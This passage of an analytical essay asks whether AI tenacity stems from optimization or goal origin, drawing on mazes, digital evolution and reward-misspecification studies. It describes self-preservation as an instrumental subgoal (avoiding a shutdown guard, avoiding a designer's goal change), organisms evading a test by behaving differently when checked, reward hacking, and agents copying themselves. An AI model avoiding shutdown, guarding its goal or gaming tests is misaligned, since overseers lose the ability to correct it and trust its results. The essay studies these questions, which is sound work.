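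The maze planner is tenacious without having a self-grounded goal, so tenacity does not require one. But this example cannot show that brains or trained neural networks work the same way. The planner keeps its value and its search in separate parts, while in a living body or a large network the two may be so entangled that nobody could replace one without changing the other.

### When the source changes the value

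Goal origin can influence behaviour indirectly, because values that are equal at one moment may not stay equal. Suppose someone unplugs the charging station without telling the robot. The typed value stays at 20, so the robot goes back every time it gets the chance. The learned value falls by a fifth after each fruitless visit, from 20 to 16, then 12.8, then 10.24. After three visits it is less than the 12 moves the detour takes, so the robot gives up.

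The battery-based value rises as the charge runs down. At 10% charge it reaches 22.5, so the robot would accept a 22-move detour that it would refuse with a typed value of 20. The three robots share a planner and began with the same value, but they come to differ in tenacity because their values have different sources.

A defender of the optimization view can answer that the designer could enter a timetable instead of a single number. If the timetable raised the value just as the falling battery would, the two robots would behave identically. That answer seems right, but the enactivists still have a hypothesis worth testing. Goals tied to self-maintenance may tend to become more urgent when neglected, as hunger does, whereas assigned goals do so only if someone designs them that way. Researchers can look for this difference in robots with homeostatic drives, which must keep internal quantities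 such as charge or temperature within limits.

The source of a goal can also matter if it appears in the planner's model of the world. Suppose the map includes the designer's keyboard, and the robot can predict that if it passes the desk, the designer will change the target's value to zero. If the planner scores futures by the target's current value of 20, it will count a route past the desk as failing to collect those 20 points, and a longer route may score better. The planner would be treating the designer as a feature of the maze. If the map left out the keyboard, the planner would have no such reason to avoid the desk.

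### Soares on long tasks

Soares's 2023 essay applies similar reasoning to long tasks, such as large engineering projects, which keep running into surprises. A system that switched targets at each surprise would rarely finish, so a system that does finish must keep returning to the same target and finding ways around obstacles. Soares uses "wanting" to mean only this behaviour and makes no claim about feelings or inner states.

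His simplest example is chess. A program that wins however its opponent moves must steer the board to checkmate from many different positions, as if checkmate were its goal. He also imagines a blender that spits out oranges, crawls to the pantry, fills itself with apples and plugs itself in. People might start to say that this blender wants to blend apples, though nobody would say that of an ordinary one.

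In an earlier comment, which a reader quoted in the discussion of the essay, Soares argued that a complete plan written and handed over in advance, which might avoid this behaviour, would be far too big. A plan that covers ten surprises with three possible outcomes each needs 59,049 branches, and scientific research produces results that nobody can list beforehand. The practical alternative is to keep a reasoner running that deals with each result as it arrives, which corresponds to replanning in the maze rather than following the script.

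Soares adds, with less argument, that a system may end up pursuing a different target from the one its trainers intended. Humans, for example, pursue good meals and admiring friends, which once went along with having descendants, but they also invented birth control to avoid having children.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that a system may be very good at working out which action would best achieve some outcome X without wanting X in any worrying sense. If asked about Y instead, it will plan for Y just as well. Christiano accepted that language models already suggest ways round obstacles when asked. But he argued that a user can change what such a system pursues by changing the prompt, whereas the usual arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what a system wants. He accused Soares of switching between these two meanings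 of "want".

Other readers defended the essay. One agreed that risk depends on whether people can see and change a system's goals, but thought this should be kept separate from the definition of wanting. Another pointed out that the answer depends on what one counts as the system. A model that only answers questions may have no lasting goal, but software that repeatedly prompts it for the next step toward X forms a larger system with it, and that system does pursue X.

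The maze planner fits Christiano's description. It finds a way round walls to any target it is given, but switches targets as soon as someone enters a new one. Soares makes a good case that success on long, unpredictable tasks requires tenacity in reaching a target. His essay does much less to show that such success also makes a system keep its target when someone tries to change it, and Christiano's objection is strongest on this point.

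In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that Alzheimer's disease might be solved through simple drug discoveries, made by AI systems with better intuitions about medicines than people have. If so, a system could solve a famous problem without much persistence. The argument applies to tasks that require overcoming surprises, and people cannot always recognize those tasks in advance.

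Some evidence connects persistence with success on longer work. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports simple tests meant to isolate abilities such as persistence and adaptability in AI agents. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software repair tasks. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8. These preliminary results are what one would expect from Soares's argument, but they do not show that adaptability causes the success, because general capability could raise both sets of scores.

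### Tenacity and the moves that win

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that what looks like tenacity or strong desire is best understood as "a property of moves that win" rather than a property of a mind. If the only way to T leads round the wall, any process that reliably finds winning moves will go round it, so determination isn't needed to explain the detour. *Resources for Chapter 3*, from the book's website, accordingly defines an AI's wanting as reliable steering toward certain outcomes, including anticipating obstacles and adapting to change.

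The wording helps explain why very different systems might converge on the same persistent behaviour. But it needs care, because people identify winning moves after the win. A system that finds an unusual solution by luck has made a winning move without showing tenacity. To tell luck from search, one has to change the obstacle and see whether the system succeeds again.

*Book Review*, a critical essay, discusses the book's example of a self-driving taxi that can work in any city because it plans with a model of the local streets instead of following memorized turns. The essay accepts that this taxi works better but denies that it must want anything. It argues that the taxi finds a way around a closed road, just as a chess program defends its queen, because its design produces that output from that input. The essay says the book still lacks an argument for why general problem-solving should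 produce lasting goals that a system would protect from modification.

*Computers Don't Want* (2025) argues more broadly that a computer follows simple instructions, and that even when the results are too complex for anyone to predict, their complexity is no evidence of desire. It attributes any goal-like behaviour to training rather than independent agency. Readers replied that brains may also compute, in which case following simple instructions would not rule out having goals.

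Both critics may be right about desire, but that would not weaken the case that tenacity comes from optimization. The script and the breadth-first planner both follow instructions, so that cannot explain why only the planner gets round the U-shaped wall. The difference is that the planner's instructions carry out a search. The critics' objections do count against the further inference from finding detours to defending a goal, an inference Christiano also challenged in his exchange with Soares.

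*Book Review* later softened its position because of an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which models graded transcripts. When the models were told that a negative judgement would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, about 74% of their judgements were positive. When they were told that a positive judgement would lead to the punishment, they judged only 3% of the same transcripts positively. The essay calls this steering by anticipated consequences and considers it a step toward having a goal, but not yet a goal. The result is at least evidence that predicted effects can change a model's answers on a task where they should be irrelevant.

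### Self-preservation as a subgoal

The same calculation can make a system avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* quotes his line, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with many different goals would tend to protect themselves for this kind of reason. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called subgoals like self-protection "convergent" because systems with very different final goals would all have reason to adopt them.

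Suppose the back wall of the maze has an open doorway, so that the direct route takes eight moves again. A guard in the doorway switches off half the robots on this route after their sixth move. The direct route then yields 20 points half the time and takes seven moves on average, so it is worth 10 − 7 = 3 points. The 12-move route round the wall is worth 20 − 12 = 8. The planner therefore avoids the guard, although its score contains no term for staying switched on.

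More generally, let $q$ be the amount by which some precaution lowers the chance of shutdown. Let $P_{\text{on}}$ and $P_{\text{off}}$ be the chances that the goal comes about if the system keeps running and if it does not. If the precaution costs $c$, it is worth taking when

$$q\,V\,(P_{\text{on}} - P_{\text{off}}) > c$$

For the guard, the left side is $0.5 \times 20 \times 1 = 10$, and the detour takes five more moves than the direct route does on average. If the guard switched off fewer than about 22% of robots, the planner would risk the doorway. The planner protects itself only to the extent that doing so helps it reach the goal. The source of $V$ again doesn't matter, so a typed goal supports the subgoal as well as any other.

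Each term in the inequality corresponds to an assumption, and the subgoal disappears where the assumption fails:

- The system must be able to affect its chance of shutdown, and its model must represent how. A chess program whose world consists of 64 squares has no move that protects its power supply, so its $q$ is zero.
- Something of value must still lie ahead. A robot has no coffee-related reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, and a system that values only the quality of its present answer gains nothing from running tomorrow.
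- The goal must depend on this particular system. If a second robot would bring the coffee anyway, $P_{\text{on}}$ and $P_{\text{off}}$ are nearly equal.
- The precaution must be cheap enough by the system's own scoring. An order to fetch coffee unless someone says stop can remove the gain from resisting, and a heavy penalty for interfering with people raises $c$.

The derivation also assumes that the system compares its options thoroughly. A limited optimizer that accepts the first adequate plan may never consider the guard. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* warns against defining intelligence to include gathering power and resources, since an intelligent system that does not do this is possible in principle. "Almost any objective" therefore means almost any objective that is open-ended or unfinished, depends on the system, and belongs to a planner that can foresee its own shutdown.

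Soares concludes that systems meeting these conditions would treat an attempt to shut them down as one more obstacle. Di Paolo denies that self-preservation can be a subgoal at all. The maze does suggest how self-preservation derived from another goal would differ from an organism's. If reaching T destroyed the robot but still earned the 20 points, the planner would take the same 12-move route.

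## Evolution as a search without a purpose, and as a source of purposes

Evolution provides evidence for both sides of the argument about tenacity. Computer programs that imitate it overcome one obstacle after another without any desire to do so. But natural selection also produced animals, which have drives of their own. Some philosophers and biologists think that the kind of selection that produced a system determines what sort of goals it can have.

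### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm searches for solutions to a problem by copying the candidates that do best, making small random changes to the copies and testing them again. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that evolution happens wherever there is replication, variation and competition, whatever the material.

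The maze with the U-shaped wall can show the steps. Suppose each candidate is a script of 12 moves.

1. Variation: the algorithm writes 100 random scripts.
2. Scoring: it runs each script and measures how far from the target, T, the robot ends up. Researchers call the scoring rule a fitness function.
3. Selection: it deletes the worse half and copies the better half.
4. Repetition: it changes one random move in each copy and goes back to the scoring step.

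Suppose the population has converged on a script that runs along the bottom row to the right-hand corner and then up to T. If someone blocks the corner, every copy of that script loses a move there and stops short of T. Variants that turn upward one column earlier still reach T, so they multiply. After enough generations the population has a new route, although no individual script detected the block or changed its moves.

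Selection on this score can also get stuck inside the U-shaped wall, as the rule that always steps closer does. A script that finishes there, three cells from T, scores better than one that finishes on the bottom row beneath the back wall, five cells from T, even though the lower path is the one that leads around the wall.

Real populations sometimes escape such traps because inferior variants can survive for a few generations. The biologist Richard Lenski and colleagues studied this in Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves with errors and compete. About half the populations evolved the ability to check whether two 32-bit numbers are equal, a difficult function that took them 17 to 43 instructions. On several of the successful lines of descent, some mutations made the programs worse, in two cases halving their fitness, before a later mutation completed the function.

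The pressure toward higher scores has a simple formula. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version of a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. If $f$ is the number of copies that each member leaves, and there is no mutation, average fitness changes in one generation by

$$\bar f_{t+1} - \bar f_t = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(f)}{\bar f_t}$$

Suppose half of a population leaves one copy each and the other half leaves three. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the formula predicts a rise of 0.5. In the next generation the second type outnumbers the first by three to one, so the average is 2.5, as predicted. The formula contains no target, and selection continues until all members leave the same number of copies.

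### Loopholes in the score

A loophole is a way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with simple neural networks that moved their joints. He scored them on their average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds, and hoped for legs or snake-like motion. At first he got tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over, some with a somersault. Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature settle before he began to reward movement.

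Peter Krcah, who built on this work, tried to breed creatures that jump, and scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few produced tall towers that never moved. He then changed the score to the height reached by the block that started nearest the ground. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times better than before. These had a heavy head on a long pole, and they kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air.

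GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, produced similar results. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs used it to fix a sorting program and tested whether the output was in order. GenProg's repair made the program always return an empty list, which the test counted as sorted. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched some stored files. One candidate deleted the files, after which every candidate got full marks. Neural networks trained by reward exploit similar loopholes.

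Krcah's population kept reaching high scores after he blocked one way of getting them, but it did not persist at jumping. An observer who thought the goal was jumping would have recorded a failure. Anyone who claims that a search is tenacious therefore has to name the outcome that determines which candidates survive.

### Ofria's digital organisms

The clearest case of selection getting around repeated attempts to block it comes from the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who was studying how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. These organisms are small programs that copy themselves, and those that perform certain computing tasks run their code faster and so replicate faster.

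At high mutation rates, speed is not the only way to succeed. A fast program may have offspring that the next mutation ruins, while a slower one may have offspring that mostly still work. Harris gives a formula for this effect, which biologists call "survival of the flattest". It treats fitness as a hill, with the best program at the top:

$$\lambda = f_{\max}\left(1+\frac{\nu}{2}+\sqrt{\nu+\frac{\nu^2}{4}}\right)^{-d/2}$$

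Here $\lambda$ is the long-run growth per generation, $f_{\max}$ is the fitness at the top, $d$ is the number of ways programs can vary, and $\nu$ is the squared size of a typical mutation divided by the squared width of the hill. With $d = 2$, a tall, narrow hill with $f_{\max} = 10$ and $\nu = 0.5$ gives $\lambda = 5$, while a lower, broader one with $f_{\max} = 8$ and $\nu = 0.05$ gives $\lambda = 6.4$, so the population on the lower hill wins.

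Ofria wanted to study robustness to mutation by itself, so he tried to stop the organisms from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Replication rates should then have stayed flat or fallen. They stayed flat for a time, then began to rise again.

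Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that some mutants had code that stopped them from replicating when those inputs appeared. These mutants seemed not to replicate in the test, so the system kept them, and back in the main population they copied themselves faster than their parents. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator.

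Ofria next gave the test environment random inputs like those in the main population, so that organisms could not detect the test from its inputs. This slowed the rise but did not stop it. Organisms that performed the speed-raising tasks only some of the time began to spread. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of looking slow during its test. If it passed, it could benefit from the task afterwards, and its exact copies were not tested because they had no new mutations.

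He finally succeeded by having the system track replication rates along each line of descent and remove, during the run, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. In the earlier versions, organisms had found two ways around the rule, both of which depended on behaving differently in a test than elsewhere.

This population fits the definition of tenacity well, because faster replication returned twice by new routes after Ofria had blocked the old one. But no organism ever tried one route, failed and tried another. The test eliminated the mutants it caught, and they passed nothing on to the others. Random changes kept producing variants as they had before the rule existed, and the rule only changed which of them survived. The maze planner looks for a detour because its map shows a wall, whereas nothing in Ofria's system represented his rule as an obstacle.

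### Circuits, grippers and broken legs

Evolution also works on physical machines. The engineer Adrian Thompson evolved circuits on a chip that software can rewire, with the aim of telling a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations he had a circuit that did this perfectly, but it was unlike anything an engineer would design. When he switched off parts of the chip that weren't connected to the main circuit, the circuit performed worse, apparently because they affected it through some subtle electromagnetic coupling.

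Unlike a planner, Thompson's search did not depend on a model, because it scored each circuit by running it on the real chip. It could therefore use physical effects that nobody had described. The circuit it produced after five thousand generations was very fragile, because it relied on quirks of that particular chip and worked only at the temperature of the laboratory.

In two other cases, evolution worked around a disabled part of a robot. Ecarlat and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box around a table, and then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close. They expected the arm to push the box clumsily. Instead, the algorithm found movements that struck the box at an angle that forced the fingers apart, so the gripper could hold the box and carry it almost anywhere. Moriarty and Miikkulainen (1996) accidentally disabled a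 simulated arm's main motor when they changed their software. Evolution took five times as long as usual, but it produced an arm that swung its elbow slowly away from the target and whipped it back, turning the whole robot by inertia.

Cully and colleagues (2015) showed how this kind of search can make a single machine more tenacious. They evolved gaits for a simulated six-legged robot and kept the fastest one for each combination of how much time each foot spent on the ground. They expected to find no gait in which the feet never touched the ground, but evolution produced one in which the robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. When they then damaged the real robot, it used the stored gaits to choose what to try, and in under two minutes it found one that worked. It could search this quickly because the long evolutionary search had already been done.

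### How far the anecdotes go

These cases count strongly against the idea that a search can get past repeated obstacles only if the searcher has something to lose. None of them involves the self-maintaining body that enactivists require. Ofria's organisms are the least clear example because they copy themselves, and some philosophers would say that this gives them, or their code, an interest in the result. That argument doesn't apply to Sims's creatures or GenProg's repairs, which multiplied only because software copied them according to a score that someone else had written.

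The cases are much weaker evidence about how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90 and published a "greatest hits" selection of 32. Nobody sent in the runs that got stuck, so the collection cannot show what share of blocks a typical evolutionary search gets past. Researchers also closed many of the loopholes at the first attempt. In one experiment, networks meant to learn which objects were poisonous instead alternated between eating and not eating, because food and poison always appeared in turn. The researchers stopped this by shuffling the order.

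Evolution can even shut down its own search. When researchers let digital organisms evolve their own mutation rate, selection turned mutation off. Most mutations are harmful, so organisms that avoided them did better for a while, but the population then had no way to improve. Selection compares only the organisms that exist now, whereas a planner with a distant goal would have a reason to keep its ability to find new ways to reach that goal.

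For the argument about tenacity, though, these cases are limited mainly because nearly all the searching happens before the product acts. A creature that falls over at high speed would do nothing useful if it met a wall. The cases show that a population can be tenacious without a purpose, but they don't explain what makes an individual system tenacious.

### Blind selection and breeding

The rival view concerns the traits that selection produces in individuals. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems will undergo natural selection as companies compete, and that this will make them selfish and keen to dominate. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. AI products seem to meet all three,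 since they vary, some succeed, and later versions inherit from earlier ones.

In their *Philosophical Studies* paper, Boudry and Friederich accept that the conditions apply but point out that they also apply to dog breeding. Lewontin's definition does not specify who or what does the selecting. When nothing intelligent is selecting, animals that protect themselves and gather resources leave more offspring in almost any circumstances, so selfishness evolves again and again. When people control reproduction, the result depends on what they want. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, which made many breeds meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich therefore call today's AI systems domesticated, because people decide which ones to copy, change or discard.

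They argue that the two kinds of selection produce different kinds of goals. A chess program has the goal of winning only in a limited sense, because it pursues that goal only during a game, considers nothing beyond the game and has no idea what it is itself. A system would be selfish if its unconditional goals included its own continued existence, whatever its designers wanted. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry calls it an unfortunate accident that we use one word for both kinds of goals. Evolved creatures have non-negotiable drives that apply in every context and go with a sense of self, while digital systems have narrow, context-dependent targets.

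Domestication and breeding don't guarantee safety. Boudry and Friederich note that people have bred some dogs to fight, and that an army could select AI systems for how lethally they home in on targets. They also accept Hendrycks's conclusion, but only if AI systems reproduce without supervision and compete blindly for many generations. Such systems would probably come to resist anyone who tried to reprogram them or switch them off.

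One objection is that an intelligent system might see what its breeders are looking for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is circular, because a system must already be selfish before it has selfish aims to hide. Their reply works against deliberate scheming, but less well against Ofria's organisms, which had no aims and misled his test because those that misled it were the ones left to reproduce.

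Harris reaches a similar result for AI systems that design their own successors. In his model, people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, but not what those descendants are like. Fitness need not rise, since each program might design a worse one. But it converges on the highest level the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. Suppose human judges set fitness, and a program earns points both for real ability and for misleading the judges. A program with 6 points for ability and 3 for deception will leave more descendants than an honest one with 7 points for ability, and in the long run selection favours having as much as possible of both.

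Harris suggests that people could reduce this risk by basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. That may help, but the sorting test that GenProg passed with an empty list was also objective. Harris's model is also simple, since its programs do not communicate or adapt to what people do. It still weakens the link between domestication and honesty, because its programs evolve deception under human control and without any drive for self-preservation.

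### The exchange in PNAS

In 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published an exchange about how close AI is to blind selection. In April, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels warned in *Evolvable AI* that AI systems whose parts and learning rules undergo Darwinian evolution may soon appear. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and people lose control. They argue that in ecosystems, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple systems.

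One of their examples is Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built in 1990. Programs in Tierra copy themselves with errors and compete for memory and processing time, and no fitness function sets them a goal. Ray expected to spend years adjusting it, but the first run that did not crash produced parasites, which had lost their own copying code and ran their neighbours' instead. Because they were shorter, they were quicker to copy. Other programs then evolved immunity, and some captured the parasites' processing time. These short programs had no ability to plan, which supports the claim that selfish behaviour does not depend on intelligence. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of the PNAS paper, makes the same point with the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals far cleverer than itself.

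Müller and colleagues think that comparing AI to farm animals is falsely reassuring. Farmers selected for traits, such as milk yield, that did not affect their ability to control the animals. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and a more able system may be harder to control. Any imperfect attempt to control reproduction also favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Ofria's experiment showed this on a small scale, since his test removed the fast replicators that did not hide their speed and left those that did.

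Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answered that greater ability does not bring a desire to escape. People have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and the best now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. This is fair evidence against the idea that ability alone creates new drives. But a chess program cannot represent the people trying to control it, so we can learn little from it about a system that can.

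Part of the disagreement is about whether current AI development is closer to breeding or to an ecosystem. Müller and colleagues describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite their own code and the better versions produce further ones, as a step toward an ecosystem. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because the agents' success depends on two sets of coding problems chosen by people. Müller and colleagues also object that anyone can copy and modify a model with public weights, which looks more like an ecosystem than breeding. Boudry compares this to medieval crops, which thousands of farmers bred without a common plan. He thinks having a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AI systems will develop the same selfish traits.

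In *Domesticated, not feral*, a short commentary published in PNAS in July, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but thought that Müller and colleagues had overstated how near it was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that uncertainty is no reason to wait when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. They also argued that breeding can fail because people can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, which may not reveal rare but catastrophic faults. They cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves without an explicit request, breaking into other computers to do so. They acknowledged that this ability had not evolved, but said it could make an ecosystem possible.

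In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders have always judged by outward traits, and for thousands of years had no idea how heredity worked. He objects that precaution can also do harm, and gives the example of countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots when COVID itself caused far more of them. He also argues that a language model in use has nothing at stake in deceiving people, because its future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone. He thinks it only reproduces the appearance of deception from human writing. He nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

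Boudry's claim about stakes is probably too strong for systems still under development. If a developer keeps the version that testers rate most highly, fooling the testers affects which version leaves successors, as it does in Harris's model. One of Boudry's readers raised a different objection, citing the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an AI platform, by agents running on OpenAI models. The reader argued that a system can act against people without malice if it is very good at pursuing the path it has been given. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for measurable thresholds so that regulators can tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

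### Which goal, or how hard a system pursues it

The two sides disagree mostly about which goals AI systems will have. Müller and colleagues fear that selection will produce systems that serve their own replication, while Boudry and Friederich expect systems that serve whoever breeds them. Neither position specifies how many routes a system will try when something blocks its way.

Boudry describes evolved drives as non-negotiable and context-invariant, which is mainly a claim about their scope rather than their tenacity. A chess program pursues checkmate only during a game, but while playing it answers every defence its opponent can find. An army's homing system would be similarly narrow, and its breeders would select it for not giving up. Companies that want agents to finish difficult jobs can breed for tenacity, as dog breeders bred for obedience or aggression.

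Drives that come from blind selection do not guarantee tenacity in an individual either. The rabies virus has undergone immense natural selection, and its behaviour serves its own replication. Yet a single virus particle cannot look for another way in when a vaccinated animal's immune system stops it. New routes appear only when later generations happen to mutate. Animals with brains are much more able to search for alternatives. *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 paper on the transfer of agency to AI, credits natural selection with making animals' intermediate goals serve reproduction. On the optimization view, such an animal is persistent because it can search for ways to reach those goals.

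Boudry and Friederich's account implies that when a person tries to switch a system off or give it a new goal, a bred system will usually let this happen and a blindly selected one will resist. Resistance alone would not prove them right, because a planner might also avoid shutdown to finish an assigned task. They set that possibility aside in their paper, and Boudry elsewhere calls it weak and speculative.

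An experiment could distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could evolve two populations of agents on the same software, one by scoring them on a task and the other by letting them replicate and compete freely. They could then train both to do the same task, check that they are equally skilled, and block the usual way of doing it. If selection history affects tenacity in general, the freely replicating agents should try more alternatives. If it affects only the goal, the two groups should behave alike until the only remaining way requires an agent to destroy itself. The agents from the scored population should then do so if it scores highly enough, and most of the others should refuse. Blind selection can also produce self-sacrifice, as Boudry and Friederich note, since some social insects die defending their hives.

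## Reinforcement learning and loopholes as optimization increases

Reinforcement learning shapes a system by trial and error, as evolution does, but it usually adjusts one system many times instead of breeding a population. The system, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a number called the reward. It chooses actions by a rule called its policy. In most recent work, the policy is a neural network that turns what the agent observes into a probability for each possible action. Training runs the policy repeatedly and adjusts the network to make actions followed by high reward more likely. Once training stops, the policy can run without any reward.

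In reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward, so the agent's goal is assigned. Researchers can keep the reward fixed while training for longer or using a larger network. This makes reinforcement learning a good place to look for the effects of optimization power alone.

### The boat in the lagoon

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

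The boat's looping may be only a learned habit, even though it looks determined because it keeps circling through fires and collisions. According to DeepMind (2020), the points for targets had made circling the optimal policy, so training only had to find the loop and store it. OpenAI did not report blocking the lagoon or removing the targets. Without the targets, a policy that had learned only when to turn might have kept circling, whereas a planner would have looked for targets elsewhere.

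Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses the boat to distinguish reward hacking from reward seeking, which people often confuse. A system hacks its reward when it exploits a loophole in it, and seeks reward when it reasons about what would earn high reward and acts accordingly. The boat hacked its reward without seeking it, because it had no concept of a reward.

### Larger networks and the wrong reward

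The boat is a single case. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) systematically studied what happens when agents with a flawed reward become more capable. They used four simulated environments: motorway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin treatment for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they defined a true reward, which expressed what the designer wanted, and one or more proxy rewards that captured it imperfectly. Of the nine proxies, some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced a consideration with a different one, and one measured traffic on only part of the road. They trained agents on each proxy, then scored them on the true reward.

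They defined optimization power as the range of policies that an agent can effectively search, which avoids the circularity of measuring an optimizer's strength by its success. They raised it mainly by enlarging the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. They also tried longer training, finer control over actions and more accurate observations.

For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as networks grew. For four of these five, it fell suddenly at a certain size, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call such a switch a phase transition.

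The clearest example involves a car that has to merge onto a motorway. The designer wants short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 cars on the motorway drive at 30 metres per second, but all 21 drive at 25 if the car merges. Stopping the car gives a higher average speed, $20 \times 30 / 21 \approx 28.6$ metres per second, even though the stopped car never completes its journey.

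In the COVID simulation, the proxy counted public health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. A real government might struggle to justify restrictions that began when the public saw few signs of illness. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk, but the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented.

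More capability sometimes increased both the proxy reward and the true reward. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks usually flew better, survived longer and collected more points. However, a few agents exploited a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level.

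The proxies were not obviously bad, since in most of the environments they correlated positively with the true reward, even in trained agents. The sudden shifts were hard to detect. Pan and colleagues tried several automatic detectors that compared an agent's choices with those of a smaller, trusted agent, and each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

These experiments hold the goal's origin fixed and vary the optimization, as a test of the optimization view should. The larger networks found ways to score that the smaller ones missed. But nobody blocked an agent's first way of scoring to see whether it would find another, so the experiments measure how far optimization goes toward the stated objective and measure tenacity only indirectly.

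### Choosing the best of sixteen answers

A network's size is a rough measure of how hard it optimizes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured optimization in language models more directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train these models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

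Testing against real people at every step would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) instead. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those comparisons. They then optimized answers against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

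One of their methods was best-of-$n$ sampling. The language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the proxy scores them all, and the system delivers the top one. To measure how much optimization this applies, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of delivered answers has moved from the model's ordinary distribution. For best-of-$n$ it has an exact formula:

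$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula follows from how the answers rank. Let $q$ be the fraction of the model's ordinary answers that score worse than the delivered one. If the delivered answer is itself an ordinary one, $q$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If it is the best of $n$, $q$ has density $nq^{n-1}$, which concentrates near 1 as $n$ grows. The KL divergence is the average log of that density over delivered answers, which equals $\ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln q]$, where $\mathbb{E}[\ln q] = -1/n$.

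With 16 answers, the formula gives

$$\ln 16 - \frac{15}{16} \approx 2.773 - 0.938 = 1.835$$

or about 1.84 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. This equals about 2.6 bits. Because the formula grows with the logarithm of $n$, each further nat requires nearly three times as many answers.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depends on $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as follows:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

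The score starts at zero, which stands for the average ordinary answer. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast it rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly further optimization pulls it down. It peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the curve looks like this:

| Answers sampled ($n$) | KL (nats) | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
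| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

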